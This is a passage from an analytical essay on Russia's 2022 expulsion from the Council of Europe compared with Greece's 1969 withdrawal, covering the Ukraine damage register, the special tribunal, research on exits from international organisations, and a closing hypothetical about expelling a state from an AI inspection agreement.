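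Some of those who supported the expulsion shared this concern. In a post reproduced by ALDE-PACE (2022), the Assembly's liberal group, French member Jacques Maire announced that his group would vote for it "with a heavy heart because Russian citizens will lose the protection" of the Court. The Human Rights House Foundation called the exclusion a tragedy for Russian citizens but also a consequence of the invasion. Amnesty International's *Russia’s withdrawal from Council of Europe a tragedy for victims* blamed Moscow, which had announced its departure before the Assembly voted.

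The opposing argument is that Russians lost little, because their government had stopped obeying the most important judgments. ESI called expulsion "the only viable option". Brummer concludes that hopes of bringing Russia up to the Council's standards never came true. The argument is convincing in the case of people like Navalny, whom the Court repeatedly ruled in favour of without getting him out of prison, and of families in Chechnya, who received money but almost never saw anyone punished.

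The argument that the Court was of little use to Russians is much weaker for the detainees and pensioners who did get compensation, and sometimes a change in the law. Russia's refusal to pay any award since its exit does not prove that the Court would have been useless to them if Russia had remained a suspended member. Russia set the cut-off for enforcing judgments at 15 March 2022, the day it gave notice that it was leaving, rather than the date of the invasion or of its suspension. It might have stopped paying anyway as the war went on, but until it left, compensation was the part of the remedy that Russians could most often count on.

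## What the Council of Europe gained

Supporters of the expulsion said that it protected the Council of Europe's integrity. "Integrity" could cover almost any benefit, but if they were right, two things should have changed after March 2022. The other governments should have been able to do things that Russia could previously obstruct. The membership conditions in Article 3 of the Statute should also have carried more weight, making other members more careful about breaking them. Whatever it gained, the organisation lost a large contributor and its legal tie to Moscow.

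### The bodies created for Ukraine

The Council now hosts much of the international effort to hold Russia accountable for the war through compensation for the damage and criminal trials of the leaders who started it.

The Council of Europe first gained a role in compensation for war damage. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea of an international record of the damage. The Committee of Ministers decided to create one, the Register of Damage for Ukraine, in May 2023, the month the members' leaders met in Reykjavík, Iceland. Euronews described the register as the first component of a future compensation mechanism (*Council of Europe agrees to set up Register of damage for Ukraine*, 2023).

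The Register collects claims but does not decide them. According to LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, it opened in April 2024 for damaged and destroyed homes and added other kinds of loss in stages. It now has 43 categories: 21 for individuals, 11 for companies and other legal entities, and 11 for the Ukrainian state. They range from torture and the death of a relative to pollution and stolen natural resources. Only harm since 24 February 2022 counts, so someone who fled Donetsk in 2014 cannot claim for that displacement but can claim for a flat there that shelling destroyed in 2023.

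The last categories opened in September 2026, and the Register became fully operational on the 30th, according to Kyiv Independent's *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational*. By then it had received 195,000 claims. UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений* (2026) reports that it had formally recorded just over 65,000 of them. The total had reached 210,000 by 21 November, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026). This is probably a small fraction of the eventual total, because one category alone is for Ukrainians whom the war forced abroad, and Agence Europe's *Council of Europe opens Register of Damage to Ukrainians* cites a UN figure of more than 6.8 million such people.

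An International Claims Commission in The Hague is to examine the claims and set the amounts. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Damage Register Now Accepts Infrastructure, Business Loss Claims* reports that 35 states and the EU signed its founding convention in December 2025, and LB.ua counted 40 states and the EU by November 2026. The convention needs 25 ratifications to take effect. The Netherlands, which leads the preparations, ratified it in September, the Ukrainian news site European Pravda reported. On 27 November Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that 13 more ratifications were needed (Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*). The fund for paying awards does not exist yet, and governments have not agreed where its money would come from. In February 2026 the World Bank put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $588 billion.

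The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression is to try the people who decided to go to war. The International Criminal Court can prosecute Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but it has no jurisdiction over Russia's leaders for the invasion itself. Russia is not a member of the court and would veto any referral by the UN Security Council. Ukraine and the Council of Europe therefore signed an agreement on 25 June 2025 to establish a separate tribunal.

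The tribunal also needs a management committee to fund and oversee it. On 15 May 2026, in Chişinău, 34 member states, the EU, Australia and Costa Rica adopted the agreement creating that committee. The number of participants had risen to 39 by late November. Ukraine became the tenth participant to complete its domestic procedures when its parliament voted to join on 25 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression*.

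That report puts the number needed at 16 or more, but the ministers' decision is stricter. Under the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), the agreement needs more than 16 participants, a budget they accept, and the consent of every major contributor. Any major contributor can therefore hold up the tribunal, and each will have a second veto when the tribunal is due to move from its first phase to the next.

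| Body | Task | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of Damage | Collect claims | Working, with about 210,000 claims |
| International Claims Commission | Decide claims and set amounts | About 12 of 25 ratifications |
| Compensation fund | Pay awards | Not created, no agreed source of money |
| Special Tribunal | Try leaders for the crime of aggression | 10 of at least 16 participants ready, expected to start in 2027 |

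Even a working tribunal could not try Vladimir Putin while he is president, because international law protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from foreign prosecution. The Council of Europe's *What is the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine?* explains that the prosecutor could still investigate these officials and publish the charges against them. The tribunal could try other leaders in their absence, with a right to a retrial if they later appeared. Delval (2026) notes in *The Special Tribunal for Ukraine* that a similar tribunal for Lebanon tried its main case without the defendants, which led many people to doubt its legitimacy.

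So far, the Council has produced a large archive of claims and the legal framework for two more institutions, but nobody has received money or stood trial.

### Whether Russia could have stopped them

Had it remained a member, the voting rules would not have let Russia stop the Committee of Ministers from setting up a court for the Russian president, though it is hard to imagine Russian diplomats sitting on the Committee while it did so.

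The Register and the tribunal's management committee are both "enlarged partial agreements", in which some members work with outside states while other members stay out. Under the Council of Europe's *Statutory Resolution No. (93)28 on partial and enlarged agreements* (1993), the Committee of Ministers can authorise one by the same two-thirds majority it needs for an expulsion. The agreement then applies only to the governments that vote for it. It has its own budget, and only its participants decide how it works, according to the Council of Europe's *About Partial Agreements*. A related Council of Europe resolution requires the same majority to open a convention for signature, and that rule presumably covered the claims commission too.

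The proposal for a special tribunal for Ukraine would probably have passed even with Russia as a voting member. There would have been 47 governments, and if all of them took part, 16 votes against would have defeated it. The Straits Times' *Thirty-six countries approve creation of special tribunal for Ukraine*, an AFP report, names the 12 members that had not joined the agreement in May 2026: Albania, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Georgia, Hungary, Malta, North Macedonia, Serbia, Slovakia and Türkiye. If all 12 had voted with Russia against even authorising the agreement, the proposal would still have passed by 34 votes to 13. That much opposition is unlikely, because a government that dislikes a partial agreement can stay out of it.

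Russia was already suspended when the ministers expelled it, so the fair comparison is between expulsion and continued suspension. Russia could not have voted on the Register or the tribunal in either case.

Expulsion may still have helped indirectly. For two decades the main obstacle to action against Russia had been other governments' wish to keep it in the organisation. If Russia had only been suspended, some of them might have kept hoping for its return and avoided a tribunal that made its return less likely. Support for the tribunal was so thin that a few such governments could have mattered. Delval reports that it reached the minimum needed for a vote only in April 2026, when Poland and Iceland announced that they were ready to join. This benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it, and the war itself had already changed most governments' minds.

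The clearest gain in this area was that expulsion ended Russia's veto over changes to the Convention's procedures. These changes usually need ratification by every party, which is how Russia held up Protocol No. 14 until 2010. If Russia had only been suspended, it would have remained a party and kept that veto. The European Union could be the first to benefit, because it cannot join the Convention unless all the existing parties agree. Negotiators for the 46 members and the EU reached a provisional agreement on the terms in March 2023, a year after the expulsion, though the EU has still not joined. If Russia had remained a party, the agreement would have needed its ratification while the EU was imposing sanctions on Russia and helping to arm Ukraine.

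### Whether the membership conditions mean more

ESI makes the fullest case that the expulsion restored the meaning of membership. It starts from a warning by Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a French resistance fighter and later minister of justice who helped inspire the Convention. Teitgen said that democracies do not turn into Nazi states in a day, and that someone has to sound the alarm while freedoms disappear one by one. ESI argues that the Council's court judgments and peer reviews are meant to be that alarm, but work only if each government wants to hear it. When a government does not, in ESI's view, the other members need to protect the organisation from it.

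On this view, keeping Russia in the Council also harmed people outside Russia. In April 2021, when Russia ignored the Court's order to release Alexei Navalny, ESI called for Russia to comply or be suspended. It warned that if Russia could treat judgments as optional, the Convention would protect everyone else in Europe less. It also thought that the Council had already lost its credibility through the 2019 settlement of the budget dispute.

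ESI's strongest argument is the one about other countries, because it does not depend on what the Court could do for Russians. A government deciding whether to obey an unwelcome judgment will look at what happened to governments that disobeyed.

But the timing of the expulsion counts against the claim that it enforced those standards. The ministers did not take up ESI's proposal in 2021. They acted only because of Ukraine, when Navalny had already been in prison for more than a year in defiance of the Court. Esra Demir-Gürsel made this point nine days after the expulsion in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe’s Sharp Turn* (2022). She saw a sudden change in the Council's behaviour but no comparable change in Russia's years-long pattern of breaking international law and violating human rights. She also cited the lawyer Andrew Forde's observation that such an extreme first case sets a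 very high threshold for what counts as a serious violation of Article 3.

Invading another member is one of the clearest ways a government can break its Article 3 duty to collaborate sincerely. The ministers have never voted to suspend or expel a state only for violating human rights or the rule of law at home.

Even attacking another member has not always led to expulsion. Russia kept its seat in the Committee of Ministers after its war with Georgia in 2008 and its annexation of Crimea in 2014. Türkiye remains a member, although it has kept troops since 1974 in the north of Cyprus, another member. A government could safely infer at most from Russia's expulsion that it will lose its place if it launches a full-scale war to subdue another member.

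ESI's own figures also suggest that the expulsion did not enforce the duty to obey the Court. If it had, the ministers would have had to consider expelling Azerbaijan next, because Azerbaijan, which is still a member, had the worst overall record of carrying out the Court's judgments. Russia had the second-worst, though it came last on the cases that the ministers considered most important, with 61 of 82 outstanding.

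The leaders had an opportunity to deal with this at the Reykjavík summit on 16 and 17 May 2023, the Council's fourth and its first since 2005. They recommitted themselves to the Convention and adopted a set of principles for democracy, covering matters such as free elections and independent courts, but attached no automatic penalty to breaking those principles. Three years later, the follow-up was still on the ministers' agenda, under the heading "From Reykjavík to the Pact" in the Council of Europe's *Volume of Decisions* (2026). The heading refers to a New Democratic Pact for Europe. This work may help governments that want to strengthen their institutions, but it does not address the problem Brummer identifies, which is that the Council has few sanctions and little political will to use them.

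The expulsion did prevent worse damage to the Council's membership standards. If the ministers had kept Russia as a full member while its army was attacking Kyiv, it would have been hard to say what conduct Article 3 ruled out. Suspension would also have avoided most of that damage, but Russia might then have regained its seat once tensions eased, as its parliamentary delegation had done in 2019.

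### Whether it deterred other members

Demir-Gürsel suggested in March 2022 that other governments might change their behaviour now that expulsion was a real possibility, or that the Council might avoid confronting its remaining members, especially strategically important ones, to hold them together. Her main example was Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and philanthropist whom Türkiye had refused to release despite a judgment of the Court. In February 2022 the ministers had taken the rare step of asking the Court to rule that Türkiye was failing to comply. Demir-Gürsel thought the expulsion might now push Türkiye to release him.

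Events have fitted the second forecast better. In April 2022, the month after the expulsion, a Turkish court sentenced Kavala to life imprisonment. The Court ruled in July that Türkiye had failed to carry out its judgment, but Türkiye kept him in prison and the ministers did not suspend the country. In September 2023 Azerbaijan used force to take full control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region within its borders, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The following January the Assembly refused to accept the Azerbaijani delegation's credentials, but the ministers let Azerbaijan keep its seat. Georgia passed a law in 2024 requiring many organisations with foreign funding to register as serving foreign interests, and its police beat protesters that winter after the government put off talks on joining the EU. When the Assembly attached conditions to the Georgian delegation's credentials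 in January 2025, the delegation stopped taking part. Georgia also declined to join the tribunal agreement in May 2026. UNN reports that Georgia's foreign minister, Maka Bochorishvili, spoke of "additional risks" for the country and accused some Western partners of double standards.

The expulsion may still have deterred some governments. If one held back from an abuse because it feared for its membership, outsiders would probably never know. Azerbaijan, Georgia and Türkiye are also the members where one would most expect trouble, so they are a poor guide to the other 43. And full-scale invasions are so rare that a few years without another one inside the organisation are weak evidence either way.

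The record can be used to test whether governments became more afraid of losing their place for defying the Court or suppressing opponents at home. Kavala's case is the best available test, because Demir-Gürsel described the possible effect in advance and the opposite happened within five weeks. Türkiye had reason to feel safe, because Russia had lost its seat over Ukraine and had lost only some rights in the Assembly over its conduct at home.

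The Assembly has become somewhat firmer. The 2019 rule change still let it reject a delegation's credentials altogether, and it did so with Azerbaijan. But a government that does not value its seats in the Assembly loses little from this sanction. Azerbaijan responded by breaking off its work with the Assembly, much as Russia had stopped sending a delegation in 2016.

The Convention has also come under pressure from countries that wanted Russia out. In May 2025 nine governments, including those of Denmark, Italy, Poland and the three Baltic states, published a letter complaining that the Court had gone too far in restricting the deportation of foreign criminals. In October 2025 the British Conservative Party, by then the main opposition, promised to take Britain out of the Convention if it returned to power. The party had supported Russia's removal while in government in March 2022.

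Opponents of leaving the Convention often point out that Britain would be joining Russia and Belarus outside it. Russia's expulsion has strengthened this argument by associating exit with disgrace. The argument may discourage some voters, but it did not stop the Conservatives from adopting withdrawal as their policy. Their complaint was about migration and the power of judges, and they would probably have made it even if Russia had still been a member. The Council still had 46 members in May 2026, so no other state had followed Russia out. It is too early to count this as a success, because the Conservatives' promise to leave the Convention depends on an election that has yet to take place.

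### What the organisation paid

Russia contributed about €33 million a year, roughly 7% of the Council's budget. Russia owed only about €7 million for 2022, so the other members had to pay more to cover the remaining €26 million or so at short notice, and the full amount in later years. Divided equally among 46 governments, €33 million is about €700,000 each, though the largest economies pay most of it.

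That sum was manageable, which casts doubt on one reason for the 2019 deal. The Council had treated Russia's refusal to pay as a threat to its work, but in 2022 its members permanently replaced the same amount. They could probably have afforded to do so in 2019 and kept the Assembly's rules unchanged, if they had been willing to risk Russia's departure.

The new work for Ukraine costs extra. Its participants pay for the Register and will pay for the tribunal, whose full cost is still unknown. The EU has provided €10 million to prepare the tribunal. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the Council also plans a four-year programme of support for Ukraine worth around €70 million. That is about €17.5 million a year, just over half of what Russia used to contribute annually.

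The effect of ending the link with Moscow is harder to assess. In 2019 the Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, called the Council "the only place where Russia is connected to Europe in a binding judicial way". He predicted that Russia's exclusion would create a new dividing line in Europe. By March 2022, Demir-Gürsel thought the concessions made to avoid this had proved useless at best.

Jagland was right about what made Russia's connection to the Council unusual, which was a court that could give binding judgments on how Russia treated an individual prisoner. European governments can still talk to Russia at the United Nations and in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but neither body has such a court. The Council also lost its regular contact with the Russian judges and officials who had worked on reforms, such as the compensation laws for unpaid court awards. That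 contact had helped only where the Russian government was willing to change, and the war had left few such areas.

The loss may matter more if the government in Moscow changes. Brummer thinks the Council would again be a likely forum for bringing Russia back into European institutions, and ESI says a democratic Russia should be welcome. The bodies set up for Ukraine would complicate its return. A new Russian government might be applying to an organisation that was helping to prosecute its predecessors and whose commission was awarding large sums against Russia. The other members, Ukraine above all, would probably want it to cooperate with the prosecutions and the commission before they voted to admit it.

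## The two exits compared

Greece and Russia both gave notice of withdrawal while the other members were taking action against them, and both also ceased to be parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The two exits differed in most other respects.

| | Greece, 1969 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Military rule from 1967, with systematic torture of political prisoners | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member |
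| Who brought the complaint | Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands at the Commission; the Assembly under the Statute | Poland and Ukraine, in the Committee of Ministers |
| Legal route | Withdrawal under Article 7, just before a vote on suspension | Suspension and expulsion under Article 8, a day after Russia gave notice under Article 7 |
| Time from offence to exit | Two years and eight months, to the walkout | 20 days from the invasion, eight years from the annexation of Crimea |
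| People affected | About 8.8 million | About 145 million, plus people in occupied parts of Ukraine |
| Remedy lost for new abuses | Cases brought by other governments | Individual applications, and cases brought by other governments |
| Outside pressure | EEC loans frozen, but American arms and NATO membership kept | Western sanctions, with about €260 billion of reserves blocked |
| Dependence on Europe | High: an association agreement meant to lead to EEC membership | Lower: a nuclear power with no prospect of joining the EU |
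| Outcome | Junta fell in July 1974, Greece readmitted that November | Still outside in late November 2026 |

The legal route made little difference to the people affected, because the Convention stopped binding each state about six months after it gave notice. Cowell finds that governments decided both states' membership on grounds of expediency, with little thought for the effect on Convention obligations. The differences in trigger, remedy and dependence on Europe matter more than the legal route in judging whether each exit was worthwhile.

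### Abuses at home and war abroad

Greece is the only member that the ministers have come close to suspending for how it treated its own people. Other governments could conclude from its case that they might lose their seats if they cancelled elections and tortured prisoners. Russia's expulsion was a much narrower warning, because the ministers were responding to its invasion of Ukraine, not to the years in which it had defied the court's judgments.

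The Greek exit therefore did more than Russia's to strengthen the membership conditions in Article 3 of the Statute, but the effect did not last. In 2000 the Committee of Ministers saw no need to act against Russia over Chechnya, where the abuses were at least as grave as those in Greece.

The 20 days it took to expel Russia make the Council look much more decisive than it had been with Greece. The Greek case took longer partly because the junta denied the torture, which then had to be investigated, whereas Russia's invasion of Ukraine was evident without an inquiry. Counting from the annexation of Crimea gives a better measure of what the Council was prepared to tolerate, and on that count it waited three times as long with Russia as with Greece.

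A new Greek government could end Greece's offence on its own authority by releasing the prisoners and holding elections. To end Russia's, a new government would also have to withdraw from Ukraine, another member state, and reach a settlement with it.

### What people could no longer use

The kind of remedy people lost matters more than how many people lost it, though Russia has about sixteen times as many inhabitants as Greece had. Greeks lost only the chance that a foreign government would bring another case for them, while Russians lost a procedure that, by Brummer's account, tens of thousands of them had used.

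Greece's withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to how much an expulsion would harm a country's inhabitants today. The 1998 reform made the Convention far more useful to individuals, so losing it harms them more than it did in 1969. Expelling Türkiye or Azerbaijan would deprive their inhabitants of the protection Russians lost.

### How much each government wanted to stay

The junta had spent two years trying to keep Greece's seat in the Council. Greece's economic future lay with the EEC, and many Greek politicians and voters wanted closer ties with Western Europe, regardless of the officers' views. This gave the other governments some influence over the junta, although American support for the regime limited it.

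Russia had made itself harder to influence by giving its Constitutional Court the power to block Strasbourg judgments, withholding its contribution and threatening to leave. These steps meant that leaving would change less inside Russia, and showed the other members that it was willing to risk a break, though they do not prove that it had decided to go.

Leaving an international organisation can also harm a state outside that organisation. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025), a summary of the two political scientists' book, reports that firms which rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves. Other countries also sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Some of this may be due to the trouble that led to the exit rather than the exit itself. These penalties could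 hardly have mattered to Russia, because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and the sanctions over Ukraine did far more economic damage than a lower risk rating would.

A closer parallel to the Greek walkout comes from West Africa. The regional bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups. The three countries then left the bloc in January 2025 and formed their own alliance. The same two researchers interpret this as an attempt to save face, which also fairly describes what Pipinelis did in Paris. Unlike the three West African governments, the Greek junta had no comparable group of European governments to join, which is probably one reason it tried so long to stay.

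### Whether Greece's return is a precedent for Russia

Greece rejoined the Council of Europe two weeks short of five years after walking out. Russia would have to rejoin by early March 2027 to match that. Brummer considers its return "extremely unlikely at best" while Vladimir Putin is in office, and thinks that even under a new president Russia might return only in the medium or long term.

Greece's five-year absence mostly reflects how long the junta lasted. Greece rejoined only four months after the junta fell. Karamanlis and other politicians from before the coup could take over at once, and the parties could contest an election that autumn. The offence had ended with the dictatorship, and the other governments were eager to have Greece back.

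A new Russian government would start from a worse position than Greece did, because it would have to deal with occupied territory, unpaid awards and possibly a working tribunal. Under the Statute's rule for admitting members, any 16 of the 46 governments could keep it out by voting against or staying away.

Brummer draws two main lessons for a second attempt. The first is that the Council should admit Russia only after it has met the conditions, not on promises as in 1996. He says the border with Ukraine should be among the matters settled first. Armenia and Azerbaijan joined with their territorial conflict unresolved and were fighting again more than twenty years later.

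His other lesson is that members must be willing to punish serious violations, which several Council bodies had documented throughout Russia's membership. He suggests that the Council could add penalties milder than losing a seat, such as fines or exclusion from the programmes it runs with the EU. But all members would have to agree, and he expects some, including Türkiye, to fear that the others would use the new penalties against them.

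Brummer does not discuss Greece, but Greece's return to the Council supports his first lesson. The Assembly insisted on an election before readmission, which gave the new government a strong reason to hold one quickly. In that sense, Greece is a useful precedent for how to readmit Russia, though a poor guide to the timing.

Waiting has a drawback to which Brummer gives less weight. If the Council had held Russia to the full conditions in 1996, Russia might never have joined, and the tens of thousands of people who applied to the Court could not have done so. Brummer cites research which found that the exchange between the Court and Russia "has brought about real change". Requiring a long list of reforms first would again leave people without the Court during a political transition, when they might need it badly and the government might obey it.

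The Council could reduce this problem by asking, before readmission, for things a new government can do quickly if it wants to, such as freeing political prisoners, holding a fair election and withdrawing its troops. Prison and court reforms take years, and the Court's judgments could help with them once Russia had rejoined. This would address most of Brummer's concern without making Russians wait for readmission until their country was fully democratic.

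### What other exits show

Two cases cannot show how excluded states usually behave. The most extensive record of exits is in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026). Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked for every exit since 1914 from 534 formal organisations, each with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. Because organisations do not report departures to any common register, they searched news databases first, then archives and other sources. This method probably misses some quiet departures from obscure technical bodies.

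An article on Good Authority, a political science website, divides 488 exits from international organizations up to 2022 into 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed "political backsliding", such as a coup, a seriously flawed election or a sharp decline in human rights. Greece's conduct fit this common pattern, although Greece technically withdrew. Russia, which the article counts as suspended, lost its place for a much rarer reason.

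About two-thirds of the withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, and governments carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. States were more likely to withdraw if their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if they were losing power relative to them. Populist or nationalist governments were not generally more likely to leave.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that organisations with more authority do not lose more members, but this is disputed. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, who found that such organisations do lose more, and Dijkstra and Ghassim, who found no relationship.

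Neither exit from the Council fits the bargaining pattern well. Both governments gave notice when they could no longer bargain and wanted to leave before the other members could expel them. Russia's threat to leave, made before the 2019 deal, fits the pattern much better.

### How often states return

About half of the states that withdraw eventually rejoin, and almost 80% of suspended states return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that a state may return because the organisation has reformed, politics at home have changed, or leaving had worse consequences than the government expected. They base these reasons on individual cases and do not estimate how much each one raises the chance of return.

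The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency. It left in the 1980s under President Ronald Reagan and returned in 2003, after UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring, and when the American government also wanted international support for the Iraq war. The United States left again in 2018 and came back in 2023 under President Joe Biden, partly to keep China from gaining influence while it was away. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Ordinary elections led to several of these changes, whereas Greece could rejoin the Council of Europe only after its dictatorship had collapsed.

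The 80% figure is of little use for estimating Russia's chances, because most suspended states are still members and only need their rights back, while Russia would have to apply again. The researchers group true expulsions with suspensions because there are too few expulsions to analyse separately. The figure also does not show how long states stayed away or whether they had improved. According to Good Authority, organisations sometimes take a state back before it has fully met their conditions, as the Assembly did with Russia's delegation in 2019.

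### What happens to the organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) used survival analysis, which estimates how an event changes the risk of a later one, to study whether departures destroy organisations. Their data cover 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020. Withdrawals in general did not raise an organisation's risk of ceasing to exist, even when several members left, but the exit of a founding member did.

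Organisations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive. The accompanying case studies suggest that the exit sometimes prompted reforms, and that the remaining members sometimes became more united or the powerful state later returned. The statistical link does not prove that losing such a member helps. For example, a powerful state may be more willing to leave an organisation that can manage without it.

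This finding fits the Council of Europe, which survived the exits of both Greece and Russia, neither of them a founder. But survival is a low standard, because the researchers count an organisation as dead only if it has fewer than three members, holds no full meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat. An organisation could survive by this definition while its members ignored its rules, so the finding cannot show whether an exit restored the organisation's integrity.

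### The selection problem

A more basic weakness of any average taken from past suspensions is that organisations choose whom to suspend. Good Authority reports that they are significantly less likely to suspend a state with a large economy, plenty of oil or an alliance with a regional power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?* describes an earlier dataset, covering suspensions from 1980 to 2010, in which other members also protected geopolitically important states, above all those with oil. Large organisations and those with demanding voting rules suspended fewer members, because more governments could block the decision.

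Organisations therefore tend to punish the states they can do without, and those states often need the organisation more than it needs them. This distorts the overall rate of return. Suppose that 100 dependent states and 100 powerful states commit the same offence. Organisations suspend 60 of the dependent states, of which 50 later return, and only five of the powerful states, of which one returns. In total, 51 of the 65 suspended states return, or 78%, which is close to the real figure. But a suspended powerful state has only a 20% chance of returning, and this barely affects the overall rate because so few powerful states are suspended.

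The offences also differ. Governments that overlook most of what a powerful state does will suspend it only for something extreme, which makes its return even harder. Russia fits this description closely, since the ministers had tolerated its earlier wars.

Greece fits this pattern less well. It was small and had little oil, but the United States and France were working to protect it, and eleven governments were still prepared to suspend it. The Council's voting rule helps explain this, because the United States had no vote and France could not block the decision alone.

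One way to reduce the selection problem is to follow a single state through many organisations. Burmester and von Borzyskowski's *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* follows Russia through more than 90 organisations where it was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. For each period, the paper estimates the chance that an organisation that has not yet excluded Russia in any way will start to do so. Russia's power and conduct are the same for all these organisations at any given time, so differences in their responses must come mainly from the organisations and their other members.

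Research has found that members' preferences and an organisation's authority together affect whether and how it excludes Russia. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, did not suspend Russia in 2022. It normally decides by consensus, which gives Russia a veto that it never had in the Council of Europe. Comparing organisations' responses to Russia helps explain why some acted and others did not, but it cannot show whether they would have treated a weaker state more harshly for the same invasion.

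## What the cases suggest about losing a major AI developer

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could one day face the choice that the Council of Europe faced over Greece and Russia. Suppose governments agree to let outside inspectors test their companies' most capable AI models before release, and a state hosting a leading developer then seriously breaks the conditions of membership. Letting that state stay would show that a powerful government can ignore the rules, but if the other members expel it to keep their standards, they lose the right to inspect its developer.

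None of the works cited here compares this choice with the two exits from the Council, so the analogy is untested. It is also hypothetical, because governments have made no such inspection agreement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes governments' international commitments on AI as soft law, meaning promises without legal force, and finds that states have the final say on how to carry them out. It also cites a UN advisory body that in 2024 found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but no comprehensive global framework.

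The Greek case is the closest parallel to the inspection problem. The junta let investigators into Athens while it still hoped to keep its seat, but stopped cooperating once it had withdrawn. AI inspectors would also depend on the host government for access to a company's staff, computers and unreleased models.

### Open and values-based membership

An AI agreement's entry conditions partly determine how often it would have to consider expelling a member. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI institutions and agreements and found two main approaches to membership. Bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, admit states that share certain values. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, is meant to be open to any sovereign state, whatever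 its political system.

The researchers also scored each body by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty scored −1.5. In this sample, the bodies that screen members for shared values also emphasised rights and safety the most.

The scores are rough. The formula adds three items and subtracts two, so a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether other people would score the documents the same way. But the founding texts clearly set different entry conditions. Stricter safety standards may prevent a body from ever including both the United States and China, but a body that can admit both may have few standards to enforce.

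WAICO's founding members signed its agreement on 16 July 2026, after the paper appeared in June (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Serbia and Russia, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, a news report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The list fits the paper's prediction that WAICO would mainly attract developing countries. The aims Gokce reports are broad, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, and do not include inspecting developers.

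A state that loses its place in a values-based AI body already has another organisation to join, one that Russia helped found. The Greek junta had no such alternative, so expulsion is a weaker threat now than it was for Greece.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention's preamble favours cooperation with other states that "share the same values". The treaty is separate from the European Convention on Human Rights and is open to states outside the Council. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: fifteen Council members, the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Serbia, a Council member, had signed the WAICO agreement but not the Council's convention.

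Only the EU had ratified the AI convention, in May 2026. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council members.

Even in force, the treaty would cover little of what leading developers do before they release a model. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Each government also chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has said it will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do.

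The United States and China are trying something more limited. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the American government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the plans in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

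Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit may already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow.

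| Body | Who can take part | Position in late 2026 | International inspection of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council members and other states with shared values | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | None |
| WAICO | Any sovereign state | At least 34 signatories | None reported |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Announced, with an incident channel planned | None, though the two sides may compare testing methods |

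None of these bodies conducts inspections, so none would be lost if a member left. The loss would be greater if governments later agreed to something stronger. Similarly, Russians had more to lose in 2022 than Greeks had in 1969, because the European Convention on Human Rights had become stronger in between.

### When expulsion would break even

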